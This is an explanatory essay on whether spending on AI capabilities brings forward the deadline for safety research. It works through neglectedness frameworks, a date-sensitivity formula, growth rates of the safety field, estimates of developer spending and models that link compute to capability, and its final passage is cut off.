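# Capabilities spending and the time left for AI safety research

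## The argument and the ideas it rests on

AI safety research is work on keeping artificial intelligence systems from behaving dangerously or escaping human control. Capabilities spending is the money behind the much larger effort to make those systems more able. It pays for training runs, experiments, researchers and the chips they all need, but not for serving customers. Many people think heavy capabilities spending makes safety research more neglected because the safety budget is so much smaller. A less familiar argument for the same conclusion is that the spending may bring dangerous systems sooner, in which case safety researchers will have done less by the time anyone needs their results.

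The argument depends on a deadline, the unknown date when AI systems become dangerous enough that the safety work must already have been done. The remaining time is the years until then, and safety effort is the people, money and computing power used in those years to prevent dangerous behaviour or loss of control.

### Neglectedness and diminishing returns

The word "neglectedness" comes from a framework that donors and career advisers use to compare problems as unlike as malaria and nuclear war. Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, created it. A quantitative version appears in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from a non-profit that advises people on their careers. It breaks the good done by one extra person or dollar into three factors:

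- importance (80,000 Hours calls it scale): the good done by solving a given percentage of the problem;
- tractability (or solvability): the percentage of the problem solved by a given percentage increase in resources;
- neglectedness: the percentage increase in resources that one extra person or dollar represents.

Multiplying the three factors cancels the percentages and leaves the good done per extra person or dollar. The last factor, neglectedness, depends on the size of the field. One more researcher adds 1 percent to a field of a hundred and 0.1 percent to a field of a thousand. So in practice 80,000 Hours defines neglectedness by the number of people or dollars now devoted to the problem. A problem that gets $100 million or 1,000 full-time staff a year scores 6 on its scale, one that gets $1 billion or 10,000 staff scores 4, and each further tenfold increase lowers the score by another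 two points.

A small budget can count in a problem's favour because people tend to take the best opportunities first, so latecomers get what is left. But as 80,000 Hours points out, neglect is a good sign only where others stay away for bad reasons, and a problem may be short of money because nobody competent can think of anything useful to do about it. Oesterheld (2017), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, warns that people slide between different meanings of "neglectedness". A donor wants to know whether more resources would lead to more promising work. Counts of people and dollars are easier to get, but Oesterheld holds that they matter only as proxies for that. It therefore helps to distinguish neglectedness, which is how little effort a problem gets, from marginal value, which is the good that one more unit of effort would do, given everyone else's.

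The usual way to connect the two is to assume logarithmic returns, under which every doubling of effort brings the same benefit. If E is total effort and k is a constant, the benefit is k × ln E. The marginal value is the slope of that curve, k/E, so halving total effort doubles the value of the next unit. In the framework's terms, k represents importance and tractability together, and 1/E represents neglectedness.

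There are decent reasons to expect a curve of roughly this shape. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) considers a single problem that might take 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 researcher-years to solve, when nobody can say which is most likely. Going from 10 to 100 researcher-years then raises the chance of success as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000, with a hundredth of the additional work. In a separate essay, Cotton-Barratt reaches the same curve for a field of many problems, provided that their difficulties are spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude and that harder problems are not systematically more valuable.

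Marginal value falls as total effort or funding grows, but the logarithmic rule only loosely predicts by how much. He tried a toy field of 100 problems, each 5 percent harder than the last, with researchers working on all the unsolved ones at once. Doubling effort from 1,000 to 2,000 units cut marginal value by a factor of about 1.4, where the logarithmic rule predicts 2. He also expects the rule to break down near the beginning and end of a field, which is a problem for applying it to a field as young as AI safety. Grantmakers do not always use the rule either. *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility* reports that Open Philanthropy treated returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default, but used a flatter curve for the charity evaluator GiveWell, on which halving the total would raise marginal value by only about 30 percent.

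### The argument in five premises

So far E has been "total effort", without a word about when. For a problem with a deadline, the relevant total is everything people will have done before the deadline arrives. 80,000 Hours' scale counts effort per year, and the organisation admits that it has no general way to allow for some problems getting much more future effort than others. The deadline argument sits in that gap. It runs:

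1. More capabilities spending makes AI systems more able sooner.
2. AI systems become dangerous at some level of ability, so the deadline comes sooner too.
3. Some safety work is useful only if researchers finish it before the deadline.
4. With an earlier deadline, they will get less of it done.
5. Because returns diminish, each extra unit of safety effort is then worth more.

Suppose that 1,000 people work on safety and the deadline is ten years away, so E is 10,000 researcher-years. If a surge of capabilities spending then brings the deadline forward to eight years away, E drops to 8,000, even though the number of researchers hasn't changed. Under logarithmic returns, one more researcher-year is now worth 10,000/8,000, or 1.25 times what it was. This rise in marginal value is bad news, because it would take another 2,000 researcher-years just to get back to the starting point.

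In its weak form, the claim that spending speeds up capabilities is the safest of the five. Computing power costs money, and developers have bought a great deal of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock is equivalent to some 20 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and that hundreds of billions of dollars a year pay for it. But as the title indicates, the leading developers don't use most of that computing power, and they use part of their share to serve customers. Headline investment figures therefore overstate capabilities spending. The relevant evidence would separate progress due to more computing power from algorithmic progress, which comes from better methods that get a more capable system out of the same computing power, and would show how many of those methods came out of expensive experiments.

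Spending on capabilities brings the deadline for safety research forward only if the danger depends on how capable AI systems are, rather than on, say, how widely people use them or how much access people give them. The size of the shift also matters, since a deadline three weeks earlier would hardly change anyone's plans. Forecasts have moved earlier. In *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, for example, 80,000 Hours expects powerful systems sooner than it once did. This change is equally consistent with spending having brought the date forward and with the earlier forecasts having been wrong all along. Models that estimate the date at different levels of spending, with other factors held fixed, are better evidence, as are past episodes in which investment rose or fell sharply.

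*A note about differential technological development*, by the safety researcher Nate Soares, illustrates the need to finish some safety work first. Its toy model supposes that making advanced AI safe takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces that many people can do side by side. The other 100 form four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people join in. If the deadline is 26 years away, losing two years leaves too little time for the 25-year pieces, even if all 900 person-years of the divisible work are done in exchange. Soares does not offer the figures as estimates. Evidence about how much safety research people can divide up, and how much they can do only once they have highly capable systems to study, would support or undercut his argument.

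The next claim is that less safety work will get done. It assumes that the field does not speed up to compensate, and alarm at a nearer deadline could well bring in money and recruits. But if the field is already growing, a shorter timeline removes the years in which the most work would be done. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, puts the past growth of the effective altruism community, from which AI safety has drawn many of its people, at 10 to 25 percent a year. If safety effort grew at 20 percent a year, cutting ten years to eight would remove about 36 percent of the total work, compared with 20 percent if effort stayed constant. Hiring and funding records are relevant to this claim, as is how much safety research AI systems can do themselves, since that could make the final months unusually productive.

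Cotton-Barratt is again the main source for the last step, the rise in marginal value. He compared safety work aimed at AI arriving within two decades with work aimed at the five decades after that. In his first model, the relative value of the two is the product of three ratios: how likely each case is, how relevant today's work is to it, and how much total work it will have received by the time it matters. He asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for their guesses. Their median guesses were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, that today's work was 1.5 times as relevant to it, and that the late case would receive 10 times as much total work. That gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so a unit of work on the early case was worth about three times as much even though early arrival was much less likely, and almost all of that advantage came from the shortage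 of time.

The guesses came from between five and eight people and varied widely. A second model in the same report matters more because it removes the effect. It assumes that work done today attracts more work later, so a field that is 1 percent bigger now stays 1 percent bigger permanently. Under logarithmic returns, that extra 1 percent has the same benefit whenever the deadline falls. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie somewhere between the two models. How much a nearer deadline raises the marginal value of safety work therefore depends on how much that work compounds and on whether returns diminish when time is very short.

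Cotton-Barratt and Forethought both compare two possible futures, an early one and a late one, and ask where effort would achieve the most. Neither comparison requires anyone's spending to cause the early future. The argument's first two premises add this causal claim, which turns advice about which future to prepare for into a claim about how capabilities spending affects safety research.

### Why a lopsided budget is not enough

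More often, writers compare the resources that go to safety and to capabilities. Air Street Press' *The State of AI 2025* (2025), an investor's annual review, puts the 2025 spending of eleven major US safety organisations at $133 million, less than the leading labs spend in a day. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, the Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026) writes that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, and compares investment in safety roles to a rounding error. An older estimate by 80,000 Hours, repeated in *Summary of 80k's AI problem profile*, was that capabilities research received about 1,000 times as much money as safety.

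The safety totals in these figures show a donor how little is spent on safety research. The capabilities totals don't affect the marginal value of a donation, which under logarithmic returns is k/E, where E is spending on safety research. If the labs' investors had put the same billions into cinemas, the ratio of cinema spending to safety spending would be just as lopsided, but safety research would be no more neglected.

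*Everything is neglected*, a forum essay, divides claims of neglect into those that compare a cause with what it ought to get and those that compare it with other causes, and finds neither kind very useful for real decisions. Comparing safety spending with capabilities spending supports neither kind of claim, because nobody thinks safety ought to receive as much as capabilities does, and donors are not choosing between the two. *What would it look like for AIS to no longer be neglected* compares AI safety with the prevention of catastrophic pandemics, which is a more practical comparison for donors. It estimates that if AI safety is ten times as important and tractable, the two causes become equally neglected, relative to their importance and tractability, once AI safety receives about $10 billion a year.

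The capabilities budget matters only if it affects safety research through some mechanism. It might raise salaries until safety groups cannot hire, or increase the work required by multiplying the kinds of system that need securing. It might also help by giving researchers better tools and more realistic systems to study. Another possible effect is an earlier deadline, but the deadline and the ratio of capabilities to safety spending can each change without the other changing. If both budgets double, the ratio stays the same while the remaining time may shrink. The ratio gets worse when labs bid against each other for a fixed supply of chips, but that does not necessarily move the deadline.

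### The view that money does not set the date

A person can accept every one of those budget figures and still doubt that spending has much effect on when dangerous systems arrive. One reason is that such systems may need an insight that nobody has had yet, and more chips would allow more attempts without necessarily producing it. A reader of Soares' note applied Soares' own model to capabilities work, arguing that if building advanced AI also includes steps that must be done in sequence, only progress on those steps brings the date closer, and extra people working on other parts do little harm. The same reader guessed that Soares would see few such steps left. Another reader held nearly the opposite view, that scaling up is pretty much the only work that moves the date.

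Spending may also matter less once AI systems do most of the research that improves AI. Each generation would then speed up the next, and the pace of progress may depend far more on the strength of this feedback than on the year's budget. Forethought expects that if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, better software will probably drive most of the acceleration that follows, which would make new chips less decisive. The feedback would still require computing power that somebody has to buy, so the link between spending and progress would weaken but not disappear.

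Chip factories, power stations and data centres also take years to build, so past some point extra money mostly raises prices. Epoch AI thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI may rapidly increase their share of the world's AI computing power over the next few years, but that continued scaling beyond then "would require an economic transformation". On this view, a dollar of capabilities spending may have shortened the time left for safety research a good deal in the recent past, and may shorten it much less later on.

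All of these doubts concern the size of the date sensitivity, η, which is the percentage by which the remaining time falls when capabilities spending rises by one percent. Sceptics put η near 0, and people who think that money drives the date put it closer to 1. If η is exactly 0, spending does not change the remaining time, so the deadline argument fails regardless of any claims about safety research or how lopsided the budgets are.

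## Counting safety effort against the time left

Suppose that η is above 0, so capabilities spending does bring the deadline closer. How much safety research loses depends on how one counts safety effort, and there are four measures to choose from:

- annual effort: the people or dollars at work on safety in a year (e);
- the budget ratio: annual safety effort divided by annual capabilities spending (e/c);
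- total effort: everything people will do before the deadline (E);
- the required rate: the work still needed divided by the remaining years (W/T), set against what the field actually does in a year.

The earlier example of 1,000 researchers whose deadline moves from ten years away to eight shows how they differ. Suppose also that the field needs 10,000 more researcher-years of work, and that capabilities spending starts at 100 times safety spending.

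| Measure | Ten years left | Eight years left |
|---|---|---|
| Annual effort | 1,000 researchers | 1,000 researchers |
| Budget ratio, if η is 1 | 1 to 100 | 1 to 125 |
| Budget ratio, if η is 0.5 | 1 to 100 | 1 to 156 |
| Total effort | 10,000 researcher-years | 8,000 researcher-years |
| Required rate against actual rate | 1,000 a year against 1,000 | 1,250 a year against 1,000 |

Annual safety effort is the same whether ten years are left or eight. How much the budget ratio changes depends on why the time got shorter. At η = 1, a 25 percent rise in capabilities spending turns ten years into eight. At η = 0.5, it takes a 56 percent rise, so the ratio looks much worse even though safety researchers have lost the same two years. If the time got shorter because of a new idea that cost nothing, the ratio would stay at 1 to 100.

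Coverage is the safety work that people will do before the deadline divided by the work needed. Here it is 8,000 divided by 10,000, or 0.8. Dividing the current yearly rate of work, 1,000, by the required rate, 1,250, gives the same result. If coverage is below 1, safety research does not finish in time.

Total effort alone cannot show whether 8,000 researcher-years are plenty or far too few, so coverage also takes into account the work needed, W. One commenter in *What would it look like for AIS to no longer be neglected* would object to including the needed work in a measure of neglectedness. He wants "neglectedness" to mean the resources a problem gets, and would put the chance of success under tractability. That is a sensible rule for comparing causes and a good reason to give coverage its own name. Nobody knows W, but it cancels when one compares coverage before and after a change in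 spending, as long as the change doesn't alter how much work is needed.

Dividing current effort by the remaining years gives a measure that moves in the wrong direction. In the example, it rises from 100 researchers per remaining year to 125, so the field seems better staffed because it has less time. Current effort is already a yearly rate, so it has to be multiplied by the remaining years, and only the needed work should be divided by them.

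### A formula that joins the measures

Take a field whose effort stays at e per year. It finishes in time if

e × T ≥ W.

Now let the remaining time depend on capabilities spending:

T = k × c^(−η).

Here k stands for everything else that sets the date, such as the difficulty of the problem and the supply of free ideas. The exponent matches the definition of date sensitivity, since multiplying c by 1.01 lowers T by about η percent. Substituting the second line into the first and rearranging gives

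e / c^η ≥ W/k.

People can try to measure the left side, and η determines which measure to use. At η = 1, it is e/c, the budget ratio. At η = 0, it is annual safety effort alone, because c^0 is 1. For values in between, it is safety effort divided by a fractional power of capabilities spending, such as the square root when η is 0.5.

If capabilities spending rises tenfold, safety effort has to rise by a factor of 10^η to keep coverage the same. That is 10 times at η = 1, about 3.2 times at η = 0.5 and no increase at η = 0. Doubling both budgets leaves coverage unchanged at η = 1, raises it by 41 percent at η = 0.5 and doubles it at η = 0. So if both budgets grow at the same rate, coverage only holds steady if money has its full proportional effect on the date (η = 1), and it rises if the effect is smaller.

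The formula doesn't imply that any particular ratio is alarming in itself. Even at η = 1, safety work finishes in time if e/c is at least W/k, and that threshold might be one in ten or one in a million. At η = 1, a change in the ratio can show whether coverage has gone up or down.

The formula simplifies by keeping η constant over a tenfold rise in spending, which is a strong assumption because chip factories and power stations take years to build. Another simplification concerns c, which is best read as the level of the whole spending path from now to the deadline, because one year of high spending would have less effect than the formula implies.

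### The case for relative funding

In the open letter *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, Lee argues for something close to the η = 1 case. The United States spends about $800 billion a year on its military, 8,000 times the $0.1 billion that Lee counts for AI safety. Lee thinks policymakers can justify this only if they believe AI risk is 8,000 times smaller than the risk the military addresses. A reader objected that the right ratio of spending on two problems need not match the ratio of their risks. Lee replied by adding an assumption that the argument needs, that the same percentage increase in either budget would reduce the corresponding risk by a similar proportion.

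That comparison doesn't involve time, but a supporting argument in the same post does. Lee argues that delaying AI is useless on its own. If the Earth had formed a thousand years later, AI would arrive a thousand years later and nobody would be any safer. A delay helps only if something else, such as safety research, continues in the meantime. Because safety and capabilities are in a race, their relative funding matters, and doubling the safety budget should do about as much good as halving the capabilities budget.

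In the formula, halving capabilities spending, c, multiplies the remaining time by 2^η. This would have the same effect as doubling safety effort only if η = 1. If η = 0.5, it would have the same effect as increasing safety effort by 41 percent, and if η = 0, it would have no effect.

Lee allows that matching a halving of capabilities spending might take four times the safety spending, if capabilities work depends more on funding. Taken literally, this requires η = 2, so that doubling capabilities spending would cut the remaining time to a quarter. A milder reading is that safety spending has diminishing returns. If useful safety work grows only with the square root of the budget, quadrupling the budget doubles the work, which matches the effect of halving capabilities spending at η = 1.

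The formula can be made more general by letting useful safety work per year grow as e^β, where e is now the safety budget and β is 1 if twice the money buys twice the work. When capabilities spending rises tenfold, the safety budget must then rise by a factor of 10^(η/β). If both exponents are 0.5, the safety budget must rise tenfold, as it does in the simpler formula when η = 1. So the budget ratio is the right measure whenever the two exponents are equal, and someone who thinks money has only a modest effect on the deadline could still defend the ratio if they also think money has an equally modest effect on safety research.

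Lee also uses the gap between the budgets to answer the worry that publicity for AI risk will attract money to capabilities as well as safety. In figures from 2023 and 2024, safety spending was $0.1–0.2 billion and capabilities spending was $200–600 billion, so an extra $1 billion for each would multiply safety funding at least sixfold and raise capabilities funding by at most half a percent. Even at η = 1, the lost time would be trivial compared with the extra safety work. The arithmetic is right, and this is one of the few uses of the budget ratio that works at any η up to 1. But it covers only money, and a safety discovery that also makes AI systems more capable could bring the deadline closer without any extra spending.

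The best objection in the discussion is that it is unclear what the money would buy. One reader told Lee that "concrete plans translate into a budget" and that he had seen none. Lee answered that an army facing a new weapon it could not counter would not cut its research budget, and that even a 50 percent chance of the money being useful leaves half the expected benefit. That is a fair reply to anyone who would spend nothing. But the formula counts only work, so a safety budget that grows faster than people can find useful things to do has a low β, even if the ratio is high.

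### Why a growing field loses more

So far effort has been steady. If it grows continuously at a rate g, effort t years from now is e × exp(gt), and adding it up from now to the deadline gives

E = e × (exp(gT) − 1) / g.

If e = 1 and g = 0.25, which is growth of about 28 percent a year, the total is about 25.6 units with eight years left, 6.9 with four, and 2.6 with two. Halving the time from eight years to four therefore removes 73 percent of the work, compared with 50 percent in a field that wasn't growing. The eighth year contributes 6.5 units, nearly as much as the first four years together.

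The growth rate is plausible. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field grew from 400 full-time equivalents in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025, or 40 percent a year. Technical research alone doubled from 300 to 600, or 26 percent a year.

Growth also increases the safety effort the formula requires. The table shows how much larger today's safety effort would have to be to keep the same total after a tenfold rise in capabilities spending, if eight years were left before the rise and the growth rate stayed the same.

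| η | Remaining time afterwards | Steady field | Field growing at g = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 years | 1 times | 1 times |
| 0.5 | 2.5 years | 3.2 times | 7.2 times |
| 1 | 0.8 years | 10 times | 29 times |

At η = 1, a safety budget that kept pace with capabilities would still lose about two thirds of its total work, because the deadline would arrive before most of the budget's growth. The budget ratio is too pessimistic for a steady field with η below 1 and too optimistic for a growing field with η near 1. These results assume that g does not change when capabilities spending rises, but the safety field's growth may well respond to that spending.

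### Work that people and machines have yet to do

The total should include more than human researchers. *Neglectedness should account for AI labour* argues that the word ought to cover all the effort a problem would otherwise receive, including future work by AI systems. Infinite ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes that contain infinitely much value, gets little attention now. But if AI systems will work through it later, a philosopher who takes it up because it is neglected has made a mistake. The essay would prefer to ask whether a problem is "non-puntable", meaning that people cannot leave it for later, and proposes four features that could make it so:

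- Time-sensitivity: people need the answer by a certain date. Safety tests before a product launch are no use afterwards, so AI labour that arrives after the launch cannot help.
- Capability-sensitivity: people need the answer before AI systems reach a certain level. If developers can only use human-level AI workers safely by monitoring their written reasoning, they cannot wait for those workers to invent the monitoring.
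- AI-intractability: AI systems won't be much help, because they lack the ability or because people don't trust them with the task. The essay's example is macrostrategy, or large-scale thinking about what to prioritise, at which it judges AI systems to be bad.
- Unattractiveness: AI systems could help, but nobody will assign them to the problem, perhaps because it is obscure, low-status, taboo or against the interests of the companies that own the systems.

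The difference between time-sensitivity and capability-sensitivity matters most for the deadline argument, because capabilities spending changes how capable AI systems are but not how fast time passes. Human recruitment depends mostly on time, since a field that grows by a quarter each year needs years to become large, while AI labour depends on capability. If AI systems do 20 units of safety work in the run-up to the deadline, whenever it comes, the combined human and AI total is 45.6 units with eight years left and 26.9 with four. Losing four years then cuts the total by 41 percent, compared with 73 percent for human work alone.

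On this accounting, future AI labour makes safety research less neglected and less vulnerable to an earlier deadline. Under logarithmic returns, it would lower the value of one more unit of human work by about 44 percent in the eight-year case. However, the 20 units of AI labour are an invented figure, and they help only with problems that can wait for them. For work that must be ready before capable AI systems can safely do research, only the human total counts, and the loss is still 73 percent. This difference is lost in a single figure for the whole field, so it makes sense to total the two kinds of work separately.

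### Which spending moves the frontier

Each of these measures requires a figure for c, and the figures people quote range over several orders of magnitude. The largest are for data centres. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined 2026 capital spending plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720–740 billion. Epoch AI expects worldwide capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026.

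Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the developers with the most capable AI systems, together used only 15 to 20 percent of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025, counting both research and serving customers. Google says that about half of its machine-learning computing power goes to its cloud business. Outside estimates from mid-2025 suggest that about half of Meta's went to the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see.

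Capital spending also overlaps with what developers spend on computing. Anthropic rents computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so adding Amazon's chip purchases to Anthropic's rent counts some chips twice.

Long-term commitments and projections are also misleading when compared with an annual safety budget, because they cover many years of spending. Any money spent after the deadline cannot have brought it closer. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports from the company's prospectus that it has committed $542–567 billion to future computing and infrastructure, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic's contracts run for up to 20 years, and capacity worth $125–150 billion starts only between 2028 and 2031. OpenAI's long-run compute projection rose from $600 billion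 to $856 billion in a July investor presentation, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*.

Company accounts come closer to the right quantity. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) made public audited documents showing that OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025. About $19 billion of that went on research and development and nearly $6 billion on sales, marketing and other costs, according to *上市前夕“负重”狂奔！OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元* by the Chinese financial news agency 财联社 (2026). The remaining $9 billion or so presumably went mostly on serving customers.

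Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic's expenses totaled $9.7 billion in 2025, with $4.1 billion going to research computing, $2.7 billion to serving customers, and $2.9 billion to staff and everything else. At two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, research computing made up 45 and 59 percent of expenses in the part of 2025 that their filings cover. Roughly half of a developer's expenses is therefore a fair first guess at its capabilities spending, at least for 2025.

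The 2026 figures are much larger and harder to divide between research and serving customers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) compares that sum, for the first half of the year, with $2.334 billion a year earlier. Sacra gives another $9.863 billion for the third quarter. Neither source gives the split, and the 2025 proportions can't be assumed to hold for 2026. In 2025, serving customers cost Anthropic about 60 cents per dollar of revenue. At that rate, it would have cost about $20 billion in the first nine months of 2026, more than the company's entire computing bill of $18.8 billion. Serving must have become cheaper relative to revenue, but the published totals don't show by how much, so research could account for well under or well over half of the bill.

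The cost of training a named model is much smaller than total capabilities spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, with only about 10 percent going to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, artificial training data, basic research and unreleased models. At MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs accounted for about 23 and 12 percent. Comparing safety budgets with the cost of a training run therefore leaves out most of the money developers spend on finding out what works.

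Denain and Wu also point out that companies behind the frontier can copy what works for a fraction of the original cost. If the deadline depends on the first dangerous system, a dollar spent by a leading developer matters more than a dollar spent by a follower. MiniMax and Z.ai also spent only $141 million and $216 million on research computing over the year that Denain and Wu examined, compared with OpenAI's $5 billion.

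Research and serving customers are less separate than they appear in the accounts. Revenue from customers pays for the next round of experiments, and a company can often move chips from one use to the other. Still, the computing power used to answer customers' questions does not improve the next model unless the company also trains on the results.

### How much safety effort there is

Safety spending is smaller than capabilities spending but no easier to estimate. Air Street Press counted $133 million spent by eleven US organisations in 2025. Even at a modest $200,000 per person, the field's 1,100 people would cost $220 million a year, so that count must leave out a good deal of safety spending.

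Spending on safety teams inside the developers is the largest uncertainty, because none of the company figures above separates safety research from other research. The 2023 discussion *What would it look like for AIS to no longer be neglected* began from an older 80,000 Hours estimate of tens of millions of dollars. One commenter added up known grants for 2022 to get $150 million, then guessed another $50 million for the teams at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Another argued for counting most of what Open Philanthropy spent on building the wider community, which raised the total to around $300 million.

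Safety spending inside the companies could now easily exceed spending outside them. If OpenAI and Anthropic put just 2 percent of their 2025 research money into safety, they spent about $460 million on it, more than three times what the eleven organisations spent. The 2 percent is an assumption used to test how sensitive the ratio is. The ratio also depends on what counts as safety spending. For example, training a model to refuse dangerous requests reduces some risks but also makes the model easier to sell to companies.

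The next table compares several definitions of capabilities spending in 2025 with two safety totals, $133 million outside the companies and about $600 million with the assumed 2 percent included. Research spending is OpenAI's $19 billion plus Anthropic's $4.1 billion of research computing. The figure for final training runs is an assumed tenth of that sum. The figure for the four technology companies is an estimate based on Fitzgerald's totals and Epoch AI's 70 percent growth figure for the largest cloud companies in 2025.

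| Capabilities spending in 2025 | Amount | Multiple of $133 million | Multiple of $600 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training runs, OpenAI and Anthropic | $2.3 billion | 17 | 4 |
| Research, OpenAI and Anthropic | $23 billion | 170 | 39 |
| All spending, OpenAI and Anthropic | $44 billion | 330 | 73 |
| Capital spending, four technology companies | $425 billion | 3,200 | 710 |

The ratio ranges from 4 to 3,200 for the same year. The research row best fits the definition of capabilities spending, although it leaves out Google, Meta and xAI, whose accounts can't be split the same way. Lee's point about an extra billion dollars for each side still holds for this row, though by a smaller margin. The extra billion would multiply the $600 million for safety by 2.7 and raise the $23 billion for research by 4 percent.

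Nobody knows the threshold W/k, so the ratio's growth matters more than its level, but growth also depends on how capabilities spending is defined. The four technology companies' capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 was 84 percent higher than a year before. OpenAI's president testified that the company would triple its spending on computing power in 2026. Anthropic's computing bill for the first nine months was 4.3 times as large as a year earlier, though part of the increase reflects higher prices, including $5 billion of expensive short-term capacity.

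Suppose safety effort keeps growing by 40 percent a year, as the head count did from 2022 to 2025. In the steady-effort formula, it keeps pace with the growth in capital spending on data centres if η is below about 0.55. To keep pace with the growth in OpenAI's spending, η must be below about 0.31, and for Anthropic's, below about 0.23. These thresholds are rough, because both companies' spending includes the cost of serving customers, and because the calculation treats all growth in spending as new. Forecasters' dates already account for the growth they expected, so that growth doesn't shorten the time again. Still, someone who puts η at 0.4 would conclude from the data-centre figures that safety research is keeping up, and from the developers' own spending that it is falling behind.

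## How far spending brings the date forward

Whether safety research is keeping up depends on the size of η, and estimating η requires tracing the effect of an extra dollar through several steps. Money buys computing power (compute), and the amount depends on the price of chips. Compute and better algorithms together make AI systems more capable. The deadline arrives when the systems are capable enough to be dangerous. An extra dollar can lose much of its effect at any of these steps.

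### From dollars to compute

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. Compute has grown faster than cost because each dollar buys more of it. From 2023 to 2025, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49 percent more performance each year, mainly because each generation of chips was far more powerful than the last and only somewhat more expensive.

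The two rates multiply to 5.2, close to the fivefold growth that Epoch AI measured directly. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so we can calculate each factor's share of the growth.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Natural logarithm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 3.5 times | 1.25 | 76 percent |
| Compute per dollar | 1.49 times | 0.40 | 24 percent |
| Both together | 5.2 times | 1.65 | 100 percent |

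So about three quarters of the recent growth in training compute came from higher spending and a quarter from cheaper compute. The split is approximate, partly because the figures cover different years. Epoch AI estimates that chips' performance per dollar improves by 36 to 66 percent a year, which puts spending's share of the growth between 71 and 80 percent. Its older estimate of growth in training costs, 2.4-fold a year, would lower that share to 69 percent. The improvement in chips has also been uneven, with performance per dollar hardly changing until mid-2024 and then roughly doubling in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

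In another analysis, Epoch AI divides the growth by physical cause instead. Each year, developers used 1.69 times as many chips, ran them for 1.53 times as long and got 1.41 times the speed from each. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 41 percent of the growth, longer runs for 33 percent and faster chips for 27 percent. More chips and longer runs both cost money, which fits the large share for spending. But runs can't keep getting longer at that rate, because within five years a 100-day training run would take more than two years, and its methods would be out of date before it finished.

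Training runs use only a small part of developers' compute, but total compute spending has also grown quickly. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that this spending, which includes the cost of serving customers, has grown fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

### A model that links compute to ability

The next step is to link compute to ability, which requires a way to measure ability. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, uses the time horizon, which is the length of task that a system completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the best systems doubled about every seven months. Compute grew steadily over the same period, and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models how that growth might have caused the time horizon to rise.

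Their model has two equations. The first makes the time horizon H depend on training compute R multiplied by the quality of the algorithms A:

H = F(A × R).

An algorithm that does the same job with half the compute therefore counts the same as doubling the compute. F can be any smooth function. The second equation says how fast algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−δ) × X^λ.

Here X is experimental compute, which developers use to try out ideas, and λ sets how much research speeds up as X grows. The exponent δ is positive, so ideas get harder to find as algorithms get better.

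Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to X^λ / A^δ. Growth in experimental compute raises the numerator, so algorithms improve faster, but better algorithms also raise the denominator. Once both grow at the same rate, the growth rate of algorithms stays constant at λ/δ times the growth rate of experimental compute. With compute growing as fast as it has, Whitfill and colleagues expect this adjustment to take only months.

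The two equations combine into

growth of H = γ × (growth of R + λ/δ × growth of X),

where γ is the percentage rise in the time horizon from one percent more training compute, with the algorithms unchanged. If developers split their research compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions, R and X grow at the same rate, and the formula simplifies to

growth of H = γ × (1 + λ/δ) × growth of research compute.

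Time horizon and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. In this model, that is possible only if γ also stayed constant, so growth in the time horizon is proportional to growth in compute. If the logarithm of compute grows half as fast, a time horizon that doubled every seven months will double every fourteen months.

Ten times the research compute eventually makes the time horizon about 7.7 times as long if γ is 0.454 and λ/δ is 0.95, the values Whitfill and colleagues use in an appendix. Bigger training runs alone would make it 2.8 times as long, and the algorithms from the extra experiments multiply that by another 2.7. A model without experiments would omit about half of the effect of money, measured in doublings of the time horizon.

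### How good the evidence is

If γ is constant, plotting time horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line for any set of models with the same algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two families of openly available language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family comes in several sizes that its developer trained in much the same way. The researchers inferred most of the time horizons from scores on other benchmarks. They also measured the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR normally would.

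This gave 30 data points over about four orders of magnitude of compute. After allowing for differences between models and benchmarks, a single slope explained 90.6 percent of the remaining variation (an R² of 0.906). The line flattened somewhat at the top, possibly because Meta trained every Llama model on the same amount of text, so the largest one had too little text for its size and wasted some compute. Adjusting for this raised the R² to 0.949.

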